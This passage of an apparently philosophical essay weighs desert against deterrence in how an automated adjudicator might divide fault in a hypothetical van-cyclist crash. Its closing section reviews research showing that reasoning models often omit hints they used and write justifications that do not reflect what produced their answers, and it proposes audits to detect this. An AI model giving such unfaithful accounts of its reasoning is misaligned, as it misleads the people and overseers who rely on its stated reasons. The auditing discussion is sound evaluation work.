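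Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, deny that causation comes in degrees. They think that talk of one event being "more of a cause" can always be replaced by something more specific, such as how much damage a person did or how negligent they were. In one of their examples, two directors bankrupt a company. One loses it a million dollars through a minor lapse that many directors are guilty of, and the other loses it 100,000 dollars through outrageous negligence. The first director's share is 91 percent if measured by losses, but the second is more responsible if judged by negligence.

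They also doubt that anyone can combine such measures into one overall ranking. Their argument borrows from the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining voters' preferences. Suppose an adjudicator ranks three or more parties on several dimensions and wants a method for combining any set of such rankings. A party that ranks above another on every dimension should also rank above it overall. The order of two parties should not depend on how a third one ranks, and no single dimension should always decide the result. Arrow proved that no method meeting all these conditions can guarantee a complete and consistent ranking.

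Baron and colleagues think responsibility escapes this problem because people don't usually merge its legal, moral and other forms into one total. But British and American courts combine blameworthiness and causal strength in a single number when they give fractional verdicts. Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, so an adjudicator can avoid it by scoring each dimension numerically and adding the scores. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give knowing about a danger compared with doubling it, because no formula can determine that.

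### Ranges for the van case

On the facts so far, the driver seems the most culpable party. The example suggests that the driver knew the van was over the limit, and the driver could have slowed down at any moment. Speeding also endangered other people. The operator made its choice calmly and in advance, which counts against it, but a schedule that rewards speed does not prove that managers knew drivers would break the limit. The cyclist's light failed during the ride, and riding without a spare mainly endangered the cyclist.

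If an adjudicator considers the driver twice as culpable as the operator and six times as culpable as the cyclist, scores of 6, 3 and 1 give them shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent. Another reasonable person could choose different scores, and the theory of desert does not determine whether the driver was twice or two and a half times as culpable as the operator.

Giving a range for each party's share is more honest than giving a single figure. For this crash, defensible ranges are 50 to 65 percent for the driver, 20 to 35 for the operator and 5 to 15 for the cyclist. Within these ranges, the driver could be about 1.4 to 3.3 times as culpable as the operator and about 3 to 13 times as culpable as the cyclist. The shares must total 100 percent, so if the driver's is 65 and the cyclist's is at least 5, the operator's can't be more than 30.

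These ranges describe reasonable disagreement about known facts, not statistical margins of error. They matter less to the cyclist than their width suggests. If the driver and the operator can both pay, the cyclist collects between 85,000 and 95,000, and no share of fault in the cyclist's range is close to the level that would bar recovery.

New facts can move the shares much further. The table starts from scores of 6, 3 and 1 and adjusts them for one discovery at a time. The new scores are also judgements, but they show roughly how much each fact might matter.

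| Discovery | New scores (driver, operator, cyclist) | Driver | Operator | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Managers knew that nobody could finish the route within the speed limit | 4, 6, 1 | 36% | 55% | 9% |
| The operator punished speeding, and the route was easy to finish on time | 6, 1, 1 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| The driver was slightly over the limit and hadn't noticed | 3, 3, 1 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
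| The cyclist knew the light was out and rode on for ten minutes | 6, 3, 3 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| The light failed seconds before the crash, and its maker had advertised it as needing no backup | 6, 3, 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

If the driver didn't notice the speed, the operator's share rises from 30 to 43 percent, although nothing about the operator has changed. On a loss of 100,000, the operator pays 13,000 more because the driver was less culpable than they first appeared. The operator might reasonably object if the adjudicator presented its share as an absolute measure of its guilt.

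This ranking differs from the one the formulas produced, which put 59 percent on the operator and 29 percent on the driver because the schedule added twice as much avoidable risk as the speeding. A desert theorist could also give risk more weight and raise the operator's share. But a large risk makes a party more blameworthy mainly if it knew or should have known about it, so most of the argument over the operator would be about what its managers understood.

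### Evidence about minds and circumstances

A system that has only video would miss most of these discoveries. Dashcam footage can show how fast the van was going, and it might show when the bicycle's light went out. It would not show whether the driver had looked at the speedometer, what a manager had said that morning, or whether the cyclist had noticed the light go out, which is easy to miss when the light is mounted behind the saddle.

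Documents are better evidence of what an organisation knew. Route records, pay rules and drivers' complaints could show whether the schedule was realistic, but the operator holds nearly all of them, including those most likely to increase its share of the blame. The driver and cyclist may have little to submit except statements written after the crash, when both know what is at stake. Such statements are weak evidence of whether a driver was exhausted, afraid of losing the job or too inexperienced to judge the road.

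A judge at a hearing can't directly observe what anyone was thinking either, and psychologists have repeatedly found that people detect lies only slightly better than chance. The more important advantage of a hearing is that someone can ask questions, such as why the driver didn't slow down or whether anyone had finished the route on time. An automated adjudicator could do some of this by sending each party written questions and requesting particular records, so a buyer should check whether the system can request evidence or only read what it receives.

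A system should report wider ranges when evidence is missing. Without information about the route, the operator's share in the table could be anywhere from 12.5 to 55 percent, and the driver's from 36 to 75 percent. A system that still reported 60 percent for the driver and 30 percent for the operator would be assuming facts about the schedule, and it should state that assumption so that the parties can dispute it.

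### Scepticism about desert

Some philosophers deny that anybody deserves blame in the sense that retributivists need, which is called basic desert. In this sense, a blameworthy person deserves blame just because of how they acted, such as by knowingly and freely doing wrong, and not because blaming them is useful or because people would agree to be blamed on such terms (McKenna 2019, *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value*).

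Derk Pereboom's best-known argument against basic desert uses four versions of a murder by a man called Plum. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him rigorously to reason as he does, and in the fourth he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Plum doesn't seem to deserve blame in the first case. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next changes that, so Plum doesn't deserve blame in the last case either. Applied to the van case, the argument would mean that the driver, the managers and the cyclist all deserve no blame.

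Defenders of desert usually reject one of the argument's steps. Many say that responsibility requires only the ability to recognise reasons and respond to them, which ordinary drivers have and a person under a neuroscientist's control may lack. Others accept that Plum is to blame even in some of the earlier cases. P. F. Strawson argued that resentment and gratitude are part of ordinary human relationships, and that a general theory about causes is not a sufficient reason to abandon them.

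Other critics object to how courts use desert without denying that it exists. *Against Retribution* disputes Moore's claim that the causes behind a crime should not soften our response to the criminal. Kelly (2012), in *Desert and Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argues that individual desert does not and should not guide criminal sanctions. She finds judgements of desert especially doubtful for members of disadvantaged groups. Her argument concerns punishment, but a similar doubt applies to blaming a van driver who had no other job offer and would have lost the job by driving slowly. An adjudicator that does not know these circumstances will tend to blame the driver too much.

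Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, another sceptic, would replace retribution with a model borrowed from public health. Under this model, society may restrain a dangerous person for the same reason it may quarantine someone with an infectious disease, who has done nothing to deserve it. Pereboom also keeps a forward-looking form of blame that aims to protect people, repair relationships and improve the wrongdoer's character. Knowledge and control still matter under this approach, because a driver who ignored the speedometer may need a different response from one who never saw it.

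Scepticism about desert has a more limited effect on a civil dispute than on a criminal trial. If nobody deserves to suffer, a criminal court can avoid imposing suffering by declining to punish. But the cyclist's loss of 100,000 has already happened and, for a sceptic, neither the cyclist nor the driver deserves to bear it. The sceptic must still divide the loss, on the basis of deterrence, insurance or a duty of repair that does not depend on desert.

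## Choosing one criterion or combining them

An adjudicator can use deterrence to divide the cyclist's loss without deciding what anybody deserves, and the verdict may help prevent future crashes. The main worry is that a share of the loss chosen for its deterrent effect could fall on someone who did little or nothing wrong. Most of this debate is about criminal punishment, and some of the arguments change when the question is who pays for a loss.

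### Blame as a tool

In 1789 Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote that all punishment is an evil and that only preventing a greater evil can justify it. Rawls points out in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) that a legislator who follows Bentham keeps penalties as low as possible and makes them rise with the seriousness of the offence, so that a thief has a reason not to commit murder as well.

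The philosopher J. J. C. Smart applied similar reasoning to blame in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). Mason (2015) describes this as extending consequentialism, which judges things by their results, from morality to responsibility. Smart discusses the nursery rhyme in which a missing horseshoe nail leads to the loss of a battle and then a kingdom. A. N. Prior had objected that the disaster was hardly the blacksmith's responsibility. Smart replied that the idea of *the* responsibility is nonsense, and that people should ask instead, "Whom would it be useful to blame?" The blacksmith couldn't have known how much depended on one nail, and heavy blame might make him so anxious that he shod horses even worse. Smart thought it would be useful to blame many people a little after such a close battle, but to blame a general a lot if he had lost it by getting drunk.

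These answers look much like ordinary judgements of desert, but Smart's reasoning can also justify blame that doesn't match how bad the conduct was. Following Henry Sidgwick, he distinguished the usefulness of an action from the usefulness of praising or blaming it. Smart would praise a captured enemy submarine commander, whose skill had done great harm, to inspire sailors on Smart's own side. Similarly, an adjudicator could judge the driver's speeding the worst conduct in the van case and still assign the driver a small share of the blame, if blame wouldn't change how anyone drove.

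In *Fairness Versus Welfare*, the economists Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argue that legal policy should depend only on how it affects people's well-being, and that corrective justice and desert should have no weight of their own. They make an exception for fairness in the distribution of income. If people dislike unfair verdicts, they count that dislike too, but only as an effect on well-being.

Kaplow and Shavell's main argument is that fairness can make everybody worse off. They argued (1999) that every notion of fairness conflicts with the Pareto principle, which favours any change that benefits everyone. The argument is easiest to follow when people are all in the same position. Suppose three neighbours rotate each year between driving the van, cycling and running the delivery company. A rule that leads all three to take precautions costs them 1,850 a year in total. A rule they consider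 fairer, but which gives the cyclist no reason to buy a spare light, costs 2,000. Because the neighbours rotate, each pays a third of the total in the long run, so the fairer rule costs each of them an extra 50 a year.

Kaplow and Shavell also gave a general proof that covers people in different positions. It starts with two rules, A and B, where each person is as well off under one as under the other, and assumes that fairness favours A. If everybody then gets a little extra money under B, everybody is better off under B. But if the amount is small enough, someone who gives fairness any real weight will still choose A.

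The proof shows that such a choice is possible but doesn't show that it is common. The legal scholar Howard Chang replied that a defender of fairness can set fairness aside whenever doing so would make everybody better off. Taggart (2016), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, also disputes the argument's scope. Most real choices about fault help some people and hurt others. If an adjudicator moves fault from the driver to the cyclist, the cyclist is usually worse off, so the Pareto principle doesn't recommend the change even when the change lowers the total cost of accidents.

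### The framed innocent

In 1963 the philosopher H. J. McCloskey described a sheriff who can prevent riots, in which hundreds of people would die, only by framing and executing an innocent man. If only consequences matter, it seems the sheriff should do it. A utilitarian can answer that people might discover the fraud, and that the damage to their trust in the law would be worse than the riots. McCloskey replied by adding to the story that the sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody will find out.

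Smart conceded that a consistent utilitarian would have to frame the man. He said he was not happy about it and hoped no such case would ever arise. He was also unhappy with the opposite answer, because hundreds of people would then die painfully.

In a civil version, suppose the operator in the van case had set a reasonable schedule, but an adjudicator invented a finding of carelessness and assigned the operator a 40 percent share of the blame. The operator would pay 40,000, and the news would frighten other companies into slowing their schedules. Each van on a slower schedule saves a net 800 a year, so slowing 100 vans would save 80,000 a year. The deterrence criterion at least counts the innocent man's death in McCloskey's story as a loss, but it ignores the operator's 40,000 because the payment transfers money without changing the total.

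Byas, in *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob*, identifies three things wrong with punishing the innocent. It treats one person as a mere means by sacrificing them for the benefit of others. It lets a violent mob determine what is right. It also subverts the purpose of criminal law, because an institution that exists to respond to murder would be committing one. The second doesn't apply to the operator, but the first and third do, because the operator would be made to pay in order to influence other companies, through a procedure that exists to find out who was at fault.

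The objection that deterrence uses people is weaker when everyone in the case was careless. The cyclist's loss already exists and somebody has to bear it, so moving five points of fault from one careless party to another doesn't create a new victim the way an execution does. The objection is strongest when a party did nothing wrong, and it gets stronger as a careless party's share moves further from what its conduct could justify.

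Bernard Williams, who wrote the other half of Smart's book, thought it more important to ask whether people really accept the utilitarian view of such questions. P. F. Strawson had already raised a similar doubt about blame. His *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) argues that blame's usefulness in regulating behaviour is "not even the right sort of basis" for it. When someone treads on another person's hand, it may hurt as much if they were trying to help as if they acted out of contempt, but the injured person will resent the contempt far more. Blame expresses that resentment. It also treats wrongdoers as members of the moral community who have failed to meet its demands, whereas blaming them purely for effect treats them as objects of policy and control. Kantians make the related point that blame recognises a person's dignity as a rational agent, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of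 Philosophy's *Praise and Blame*.

Strawson accepted that people may have good reason to change or drop a practice of blame that turns out not to work. But his argument raises a practical problem for deterrence. Blame may influence people partly because they believe it is sincere, so a driver who learns that an adjudicator chose 60 percent to influence other drivers may treat the figure as a fee and feel no shame about it.

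One solution is to express blame only in the separate statement of how serious each party's fault was, and to present the percentage as a division of the cost. Strawson's objection then applies to the statement but has much less force against the percentage. But the law calls the percentage a share of fault or responsibility, and most people will probably read it as blame.

### Recent forward-looking accounts

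Several philosophers have tried to keep Smart's idea while answering Strawson. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Manuel Vargas argues that praise and blame, taken as a whole, are worthwhile because they help people recognise moral considerations and act on them. This justifies the general practice rather than each act of blame, so a person who blames the van driver doesn't need to calculate whether doing so will help, and shouldn't blame someone who did nothing wrong just because blaming them would help.

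Victoria McGeer compares blame to scaffolding. When people blame a driver, they treat the driver as someone who can understand the complaint and do better, which helps the driver develop that ability. Anneli Jefferson goes further in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited* (2019), defining responsible agents as those who can develop or maintain moral agency by being held responsible. On her account, responsibility comes in degrees, and some people may not be responsible because blame can't influence them in this way.

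These accounts give a deterrence-based adjudicator less support than they may seem to. On these accounts, blame is meant to make people better moral agents, which is different from reducing crashes. A delivery company might slow its schedule only to save money, and the deterrence criterion would count that as a complete success. These accounts also depend on the person understanding what they did wrong, and a percentage alone explains very little. A driver with a flat insurance premium may ignore the financial effect of a verdict but still respond to a clear explanation of the danger, so Jefferson's test wouldn't necessarily excuse that driver.

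### Rules that an adjudicator could announce

Rawls answers the framed-innocent objection by separating the work of judges from that of legislators. If a child asks why a man called J is in jail, a parent can answer that J robbed a bank. If the child asks why people put each other in jail at all, the parent can answer that it protects everyone. Judges deal with people like J and look to the past, while legislators look to the future when they decide whether to have jails and what to punish. A utilitarian can therefore support a system in which judges may punish only people who have broken the law.

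To test the idea, Rawls imagines an institution called "telishment", which lets senior judges, police and ministers secretly convict an innocent person if they think it would benefit society, but only during a wave of similar crimes. Nobody could check whether the officials were acting within their authority. People would wonder whether a convicted man was really guilty, and whether they might be convicted next. Rawls concludes that such an institution would almost certainly do more harm than good, even by utilitarian standards.

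Rawls also compares punishment to a system of prices, which influences people only if they know the prices before they act. Telishment would be like a shop where prices changed at random and customers learned them only after agreeing to buy. The same problem arises if an adjudicator blames careful operators, because they then gain little or nothing by taking care.

Rawls's argument suggests testing an automated adjudicator by asking whether the organisation running it could publish how it sets shares of blame, including any exceptions, and still get the results it wants. Inventing a finding against the careful operator fails this test, because other companies would ignore a verdict they knew was false.

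An unfair rule can still pass the publicity test. Suppose a legislature announced that any cyclist whose light fails will bear at least 25 percent of the loss, because verdicts change how cyclists behave but not how drivers do. This rule would depend on publicity, since cyclists who hadn't heard of it wouldn't buy spare lights. The test therefore protects people from deception, but it would still let a slightly careless cyclist bear an openly disproportionate share of the loss.

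McCloskey similarly argued, against utilitarians who judge rules instead of individual acts, that an unjust system of punishment might sometimes be more useful than a just one. Byas develops this into an objection to theories like Rawls's. In one example, vigilantes will brutally attack blasphemers unless the legislature passes a blasphemy law, which courts would enforce mostly with fines. A legislature that looks only at consequences should pass the law, even though blasphemy doesn't deserve a fine. The judges then convict only people who broke the law, so Rawls's division of labour between legislature and judges works as intended, but morally innocent people still suffer for the benefit of others.

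Byas takes another example from Saul Smilansky, who argued that utilitarians might have to weaken standards of evidence. If people are much more likely to be victims of crime than to be wrongly convicted, easier convictions could make an innocent person safer overall. A legislature could apply the same reasoning to delivery companies and let adjudicators find them at fault on thin evidence. Byas grants that supporters of divided systems can reply, for example by predicting bad long-term effects, but notes that the sheriff's defenders can reply in the same way.

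### An adjudicator that can calculate each case

Rawls argues against telishment partly on the grounds that human officials make mistakes, abuse their powers and are hard to supervise. A machine might do better. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and restricted utilitarianism*, regarded moral rules as rules of thumb that people use because of practical limits. An adjudicator that could predict the effect of every possible verdict might seem not to need such rules.

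However, deciding each case by its effects can weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose the van driver retires after the crash and the verdict is confidential. No share of fault will now change the driver's conduct or anyone else's, so an adjudicator that considered only future effects might assign the driver no fault and save the cost of collecting the money. Once other drivers close to retirement expected this, they would have less reason to slow down. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The usual solution is to commit to a rule in advance and apply it even when doing so has no benefit in the current case.

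Case-by-case calculation also rewards people for being hard to influence. If the adjudicator lowers a driver's share of the blame because a flat insurance premium makes the driver indifferent to verdicts, drivers have a reason to prefer flat premiums. Two drivers who sped in the same way could receive very different shares because one cared more about money. An adjudicator that included these reactions in its calculation would usually favour a stable rule based on conduct. Rawls's argument about prices therefore holds even for an adjudicator that never miscalculates.

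Secrecy is also harder to maintain at scale. Smart discusses a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked people to heat their homes to no more than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Because almost everybody else will comply, Smart accepts that the Frenchman ought to use extra fuel if he can keep it secret, although other people should condemn him if they find out. One person might keep such a secret. But if an adjudicator secretly departs from its published rule in 1,000 cases, and each departure has a one in a thousand chance of being discovered, the chance that people discover at least one is about 63 percent, and a single discovery would make them doubt every other verdict.

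An organisation can still use a system that calculates deterrent effects when it designs the rule. It can compare possible rules, publish the one it chooses, and let people enter their circumstances before they act to see what share of the blame they would probably receive. But a perfect forecast would make the objection to using people more pressing, because uncertainty about whether sacrificing an innocent party would work could no longer serve as an excuse.

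### Who should choose the aim

A common view is that a legislature should decide whether fault rules aim at deterrence, and an adjudicator should apply that decision. Matthew Altman, whose theory of punishment Byas discusses, defends a version of this division, partly because, he argues, legislatures are better placed to study a policy's wide effects and courts to judge what a particular person did. But an automated adjudicator with years of crash records might have more information about a policy's wide effects than most legislators do.

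The better reason for leaving the choice to a legislature is that knowledge alone can't settle it. Someone has to decide whether cyclists should pay more so that everybody's accident costs fall, and cyclists can't vote an adjudicator out. Parties to a commercial contract can agree on a criterion for their own disputes, but the cyclist has no such agreement with the delivery company. Legislatures can be unfair too, as the influence of insurers on American bars suggests, but their decisions are public, and people who object can campaign to change them.

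Training a system on past decisions avoids choosing an aim, but it can preserve old mistakes. Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, examines a proposal by the legal scholar Vincent Chiao to show judges a prediction based on earlier sentences for similar crimes. Judges' sentences vary widely. One Nebraska judge gave drug offenders twice as many months in prison as a colleague did in similar cases. The prediction would probably pull sentences towards the average, but Ryberg points out that the average sentence may itself be undeserved. Many theorists of proportionate punishment think current sentences are far too long.

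The same can happen with fault. Suppose a cyclist deserves a 10 percent share, and two arbitrators would have given 25 and 65 percent. A system that always gives 45 percent removes the disagreement, but the average error is still 35 points. Chiao thinks people should compare AI with current practice instead of with an unrealistic ideal. A chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* replies that nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing what ideal it should approach.

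In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi (2024) rejects AI judges even if they always reach the right result. Afrouzi imagines a Martian who can predict every judge's decision from the positions of physical particles, and a "syntax monster" that can predict them from patterns in earlier texts. Suppose the monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the only true answer is that certain words tend to follow others. That explains the prediction but gives Tom no reason to pay. Afrouzi argues that AI systems which decide by correlation have the same defect, and that a legal decision should rest on reasons that at least attempt to justify it.

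The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks an AI judge only needs to write a persuasive argument for its result, whether or not the argument produced the result. Afrouzi answers that a justification added afterwards isn't the basis of the decision. A human judge could supply a proper basis by deciding the case afresh, but then the AI judge would be redundant. A busy judge might also simply approve the AI's draft.

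This argument depends on the claim that AI systems will always decide by correlation, which is hard to establish for every future system. If the argument is right, it affects forecasting much less than judging. Afrouzi accepts that the monster could replace an economist who makes daily market predictions, because nobody expects a forecast to have a moral justification. An AI system could therefore estimate how many cyclists would buy a spare light at each share, while a person or a legislature decided whether that justified raising the share.

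### What people do when they punish

People may find it hard to apply deterrence even when they mean to. Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson tested this in *Why Do We Punish?* (2002), three studies with about 1,000 participants in total. They varied facts that matter for desert, such as the seriousness of the crime, and facts that matter for deterrence, such as how often offenders go undetected. The sentences people chose depended strongly on seriousness but hardly at all on the detection rate. Many participants said they favoured deterrence, yet their sentences followed desert.

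Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found a similar result for punitive damages in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (2000). Participants decided how much a company should pay for injuring someone. They did not set higher payments when the wrong was less likely to be detected, although the multiplier principle requires higher payments in such cases.

Given these findings, annotators told to label cases by deterrent effect will probably label them by desert instead. A human arbitrator who revises the system's drafts may also push them back towards desert without noticing. An organisation building a deterrence-based system would therefore have to calculate the deterrent effects separately instead of asking people for their overall impression.

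In *The Utility of Desert* (1997), Robinson and Darley also argue that people obey the law partly because they regard it as a reliable guide to right and wrong. They say that when the law violates shared intuitions about who deserves punishment, it loses that authority and people become less willing to comply. If so, deterrence is itself a reason for an adjudicator to follow ordinary views of desert. Janice Nadler's experiments in *Flouting the Law* (2005) offer some support, since people who had read about unjust laws said they were more willing to break unrelated ones.

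Critics doubt that people share intuitions about desert and that departing from those intuitions makes people less likely to obey the law. Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman argued in 2010 that judgements about wrongdoing depend heavily on culture and can change. Christopher Slobogin and Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein ran their own studies for *Putting Desert in Its Place* (2013) and concluded that supporters of the theory had overstated its case. People who say they would break a law also may not do so. Shared intuitions can be prejudiced, and a system that followed them would reproduce the prejudice.

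The effect on compliance is probably weaker still for shares of fault. A sentence for murder may be national news, but few people will hear that a cyclist was assigned 25 percent of the fault instead of 10. The parties and their insurers will, and they may be less willing to accept later verdicts or hand over records. An organisation could measure this by checking whether appeals become more common when shares move away from what people think the parties deserve.

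### A range set by desert

Rawls gives deterrence to the legislature and desert to the judge. An adjudicator can also use both to set a single share of blame. H. L. A. Hart distinguished the general aim of punishment from its distribution, meaning who may be punished and how much. The aim can be to prevent harm even if the distribution has to respect what each person did. The criminologist Norval Morris proposed something similar for sentencing, with desert ruling out sentences that are clearly too harsh or too lenient and other purposes determining the choice among the rest.

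For shares of fault, the design has four steps:

1. The adjudicator decides who fell below the standard of care. A party who met it gets no share, however useful blaming that party would be.
2. It sets a range for each careless party, based on how blameworthy the party's conduct was.
3. It chooses the shares within those ranges that lead to the lowest total cost of precautions and accidents.
4. If the evidence doesn't favour any shares within the ranges, it uses its best estimate of desert.

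In the van case, the defensible ranges were 50 to 65 percent for the driver, 20 to 35 for the operator and 5 to 15 for the cyclist. Suppose first that the shares are fixed whatever the parties do. The driver needs 60 percent to have enough reason to slow down and the operator needs 20, so shares of 60, 30 and 10 satisfy both criteria. At exactly 60 percent the driver only breaks even by slowing down, so 61, 29 and 10 would be safer. The cyclist still doesn't buy a light, but no fixed division would give all three parties enough reason to take precautions.

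The criteria conflict if the driver has insurance with a flat premium and ignores the verdict. The best remaining option for deterrence is then to get both the operator and the cyclist to take precautions, which requires assigning the cyclist at least 25 percent of the blame. That is above the cyclist's range and two and a half times the best estimate of what the cyclist deserves. If the adjudicator keeps to the range, only the operator takes its precaution, and the yearly cost of precautions and crashes is 2,200 instead of 2,050.

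| How the adjudicator sets shares | Does the driver respond? | Yearly cost on deterrence alone | Yearly cost within the desert ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Yes | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Fixed shares | No | 2,050 | 2,200 |
| Standard of care | No | 2,050 | 2,050 |

In the middle row, protecting the cyclist costs 150 a year. That is small for one van, but across 10,000 similar vans it would be 1.5 million a year and 20 more crashes. Anyone who adopts the range should accept that some cyclists will suffer injuries that a harsher rule would have prevented.

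The harsher rule also has a cost, which would fall on cyclists. With a 10 percent share of the blame, the cyclist bears an expected 200 a year. With 25 percent, the cyclist spends 50 on a light and still bears an expected 450, for a total of 500. The cyclist loses 300 a year so that everyone else can gain 450. The same safety could be achieved without giving anybody an undeserved share if a city gave cyclists spare lights, at 50 each, or if insurers charged drivers according to their records.

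The last row of the table shows that a standard of care removes the conflict in this example. If the operator has slowed its schedule and the driver keeps speeding, the expected loss is 2,000 a year, and the cyclist can avoid any share of it by buying a spare light. The light costs 50 a year, or 2.5 percent of that loss, so any share in the cyclist's range of 5 to 15 percent is a sufficient reason to buy one.

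Mistakes about fault narrow this margin. If the adjudicator is right about the cyclist's carelessness 80 percent of the time, the cyclist needs a share of about 4 percent. At 60 percent accuracy, the required share is about 10 percent. It exceeds 15 percent, the top of the range, only if accuracy is below about 56 percent, which is barely better than guessing.

Byas raises two doubts about using desert as a limit. First, someone must measure what people deserve before the rules exist, which is awkward for anyone who chose deterrence because desert seemed impossible to measure. Second, what the cyclist deserves partly depends on the standard of care, since it is hard to blame anyone for riding without a spare light unless people could reasonably expect them to carry one. A range needs less precision than a single figure, but it doesn't remove this problem.

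Byas also suspects that a theory with such a limit is really a theory of desert, because many retributivists already let consequences influence deserved punishments. This may be true, but the distinction matters more for classifying theories than for designing an adjudicator.

A more practical danger is that an automated adjudicator will always choose the same end of the range. One judge might give the driver 52 percent and another 63. A system that follows deterrence would give 61 every time, compared with 57.5 at the midpoint of the range. The difference costs the driver or the driver's insurer 3,500 on each loss of 100,000. Each verdict is defensible by itself, but drivers as a group would pay more than they deserve, judging by the midpoint. An auditor can check for this by comparing the average share for each type of party with the midpoint of its range.

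The system would rarely have enough crash data to complete the third step. Most verdicts would therefore use the best estimate of desert, and deterrence would mainly influence the standard of care. Even with good data, a British adjudicator would probably need a legislature's permission to adjust shares of blame within the range to prevent future accidents.

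## Giving reasons for an exact percentage

If an adjudicator assigns the van driver 65 percent of the fault instead of 60, the driver or the driver's insurer pays an extra 5,000 on a loss of 100,000, so the driver can fairly ask for a reason. A court can usually explain who was more at fault and roughly how much more, but it can seldom explain the exact figure.

### What would explain 65 instead of 60

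A judge can explain why the driver was more at fault than the cyclist by pointing out that the driver knew the van was over the limit, while the cyclist's light failed during the ride. The driver and the cyclist can both check those claims against the evidence.

A judge can explain roughly how much more one party is to blame than the other by comparing the dangers they created, citing earlier cases, and saying why 20 percent would be too low for someone who knowingly sped. Reasonable judges will still differ on the percentage, as the three courts in *Jackson v Murray* did.

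A driver assigned 60 percent of the fault has 1.5 times as much as the cyclist and the operator together, and a driver assigned 65 percent has nearly 1.9 times as much. It is hard to imagine evidence that would show one ratio to be right and the other wrong. A judge can say that another court chose 65 in a similar case, or that a fault chart starts there. Either fact explains where the number came from, but not why it is better than 60.

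A judge can also explain the five points by a single fact, for example that the share would have been 60 if the operator had not warned the driver about speeding a month earlier. This gives the driver something specific to dispute. But the judge still has to assume a starting point of 60 and decide that ignoring a warning adds five points, and nobody could defend either number to the nearest point.

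A formula can show all the arithmetic behind an exact percentage, but the result is only as precise as the estimates it uses. A language model can fluently justify almost any figure, so an auditor can test its reasons by asking it to justify 60 percent and then 65 percent on the same facts. If both answers are equally convincing, the model's reasons don't support choosing one figure over the other.

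### The same driver under each criterion

In the van case, the best estimate of the driver's share on desert was 60 percent. One of the best fixed divisions for deterrence gave the driver 65. Reasons for the desert verdict might read:

> The driver knew the van was over the speed limit, could have slowed down at any moment, and endangered other people by speeding. The operator's schedule rewarded speed, but there is no evidence that managers knew drivers would break the limit. The cyclist's light failed during the ride, and riding without a spare mainly endangered the cyclist. The driver was about twice as culpable as the operator and six times as culpable as the cyclist, which makes the driver's share of the blame 60 percent. Any figure from 50 to 65 percent would be reasonable.

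Reasons for the deterrence verdict would be very different:

> Slowing down costs a driver on this kind of route about 300 a year and reduces expected losses by about 500. Drivers who weigh these costs will slow down only if they expect to bear more than 60 percent of each loss. The driver's share in every crash of this type is therefore 65 percent, which allows for small errors in the estimates. The share would be the same if this driver had kept to the limit.

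The driver could answer most of the desert reasons with evidence, such as a faulty speedometer or a message in which a manager told drivers to ignore the limit. The deterrence reasons depend on how drivers in general behave, so proof that this driver would have slowed down for a 30 percent share would make no difference. The driver would need crash records from thousands of vans to dispute the estimate of 500.

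A drivers' union or an insurer might have those records. An organisation that sets shares for deterrence should therefore publish its estimates and let such groups challenge them before the rule takes effect. This would also help it pass the publicity test. In an individual case, the driver could then argue only that the crash was of a different type.

The deterrence reasons seem to explain the exact figure better, since 65 percent is a calculated threshold of 60 percent plus a margin. But if slowing down costs the driver 330 a year, the threshold is 66 percent, and a 65 percent share would not make the driver slow down. If the adjudicator uses a standard of care and judges carelessness accurately, the driver can at least dispute the finding about speed. Any share above 10 percent is then enough to make the driver slow down, so deterrence gives no reason to prefer 65 percent to 60.

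### Whether the stated reasons produced the number

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and consider it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. One test puts a hint about the answer in the question and checks whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models often mentioned such hints less than 20 percent of the time. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes earlier work in which an irrelevant change, reordering the multiple-choice options, altered models' answers but not their written reasoning.

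In a dispute over fault, the hint could be a number in one party's submission. If the operator's lawyer writes that the driver was at least 70 percent to blame, a model might move towards 70 and give only the van's speed as its reason. An auditor can check for this by submitting the case with and without the lawyer's number.

Faithfulness also depends on the task. According to the research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model can't reach the answer without it, but a model can keep writing long after its answer is fixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, but it used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

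A model may need to write out steps to calculate a van's stopping distance, but it probably doesn't need them to choose 65 percent of the fault instead of 60. Its explanation of the exact figure may therefore be the least reliable part of its reasons. This is an inference, because the hint and reordering experiments used questions with fixed answers, not shares of fault.

Several tests could show whether a model's reasoning affects its percentages. An auditor can ask for the percentage without any reasoning. If the figure is the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary. If the auditor can edit the chain of thought, they can also insert a mistake, such as a much lower speed for the van, and see whether the driver's share falls. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a test that changes the factor identified as decisive in the reasoning. If that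 factor is the driver's knowledge of the speed, the auditor changes the evidence so that the driver hadn't noticed the speed. If the share stays at 65, that knowledge probably didn't produce the figure.

### What the law requires in December 2026

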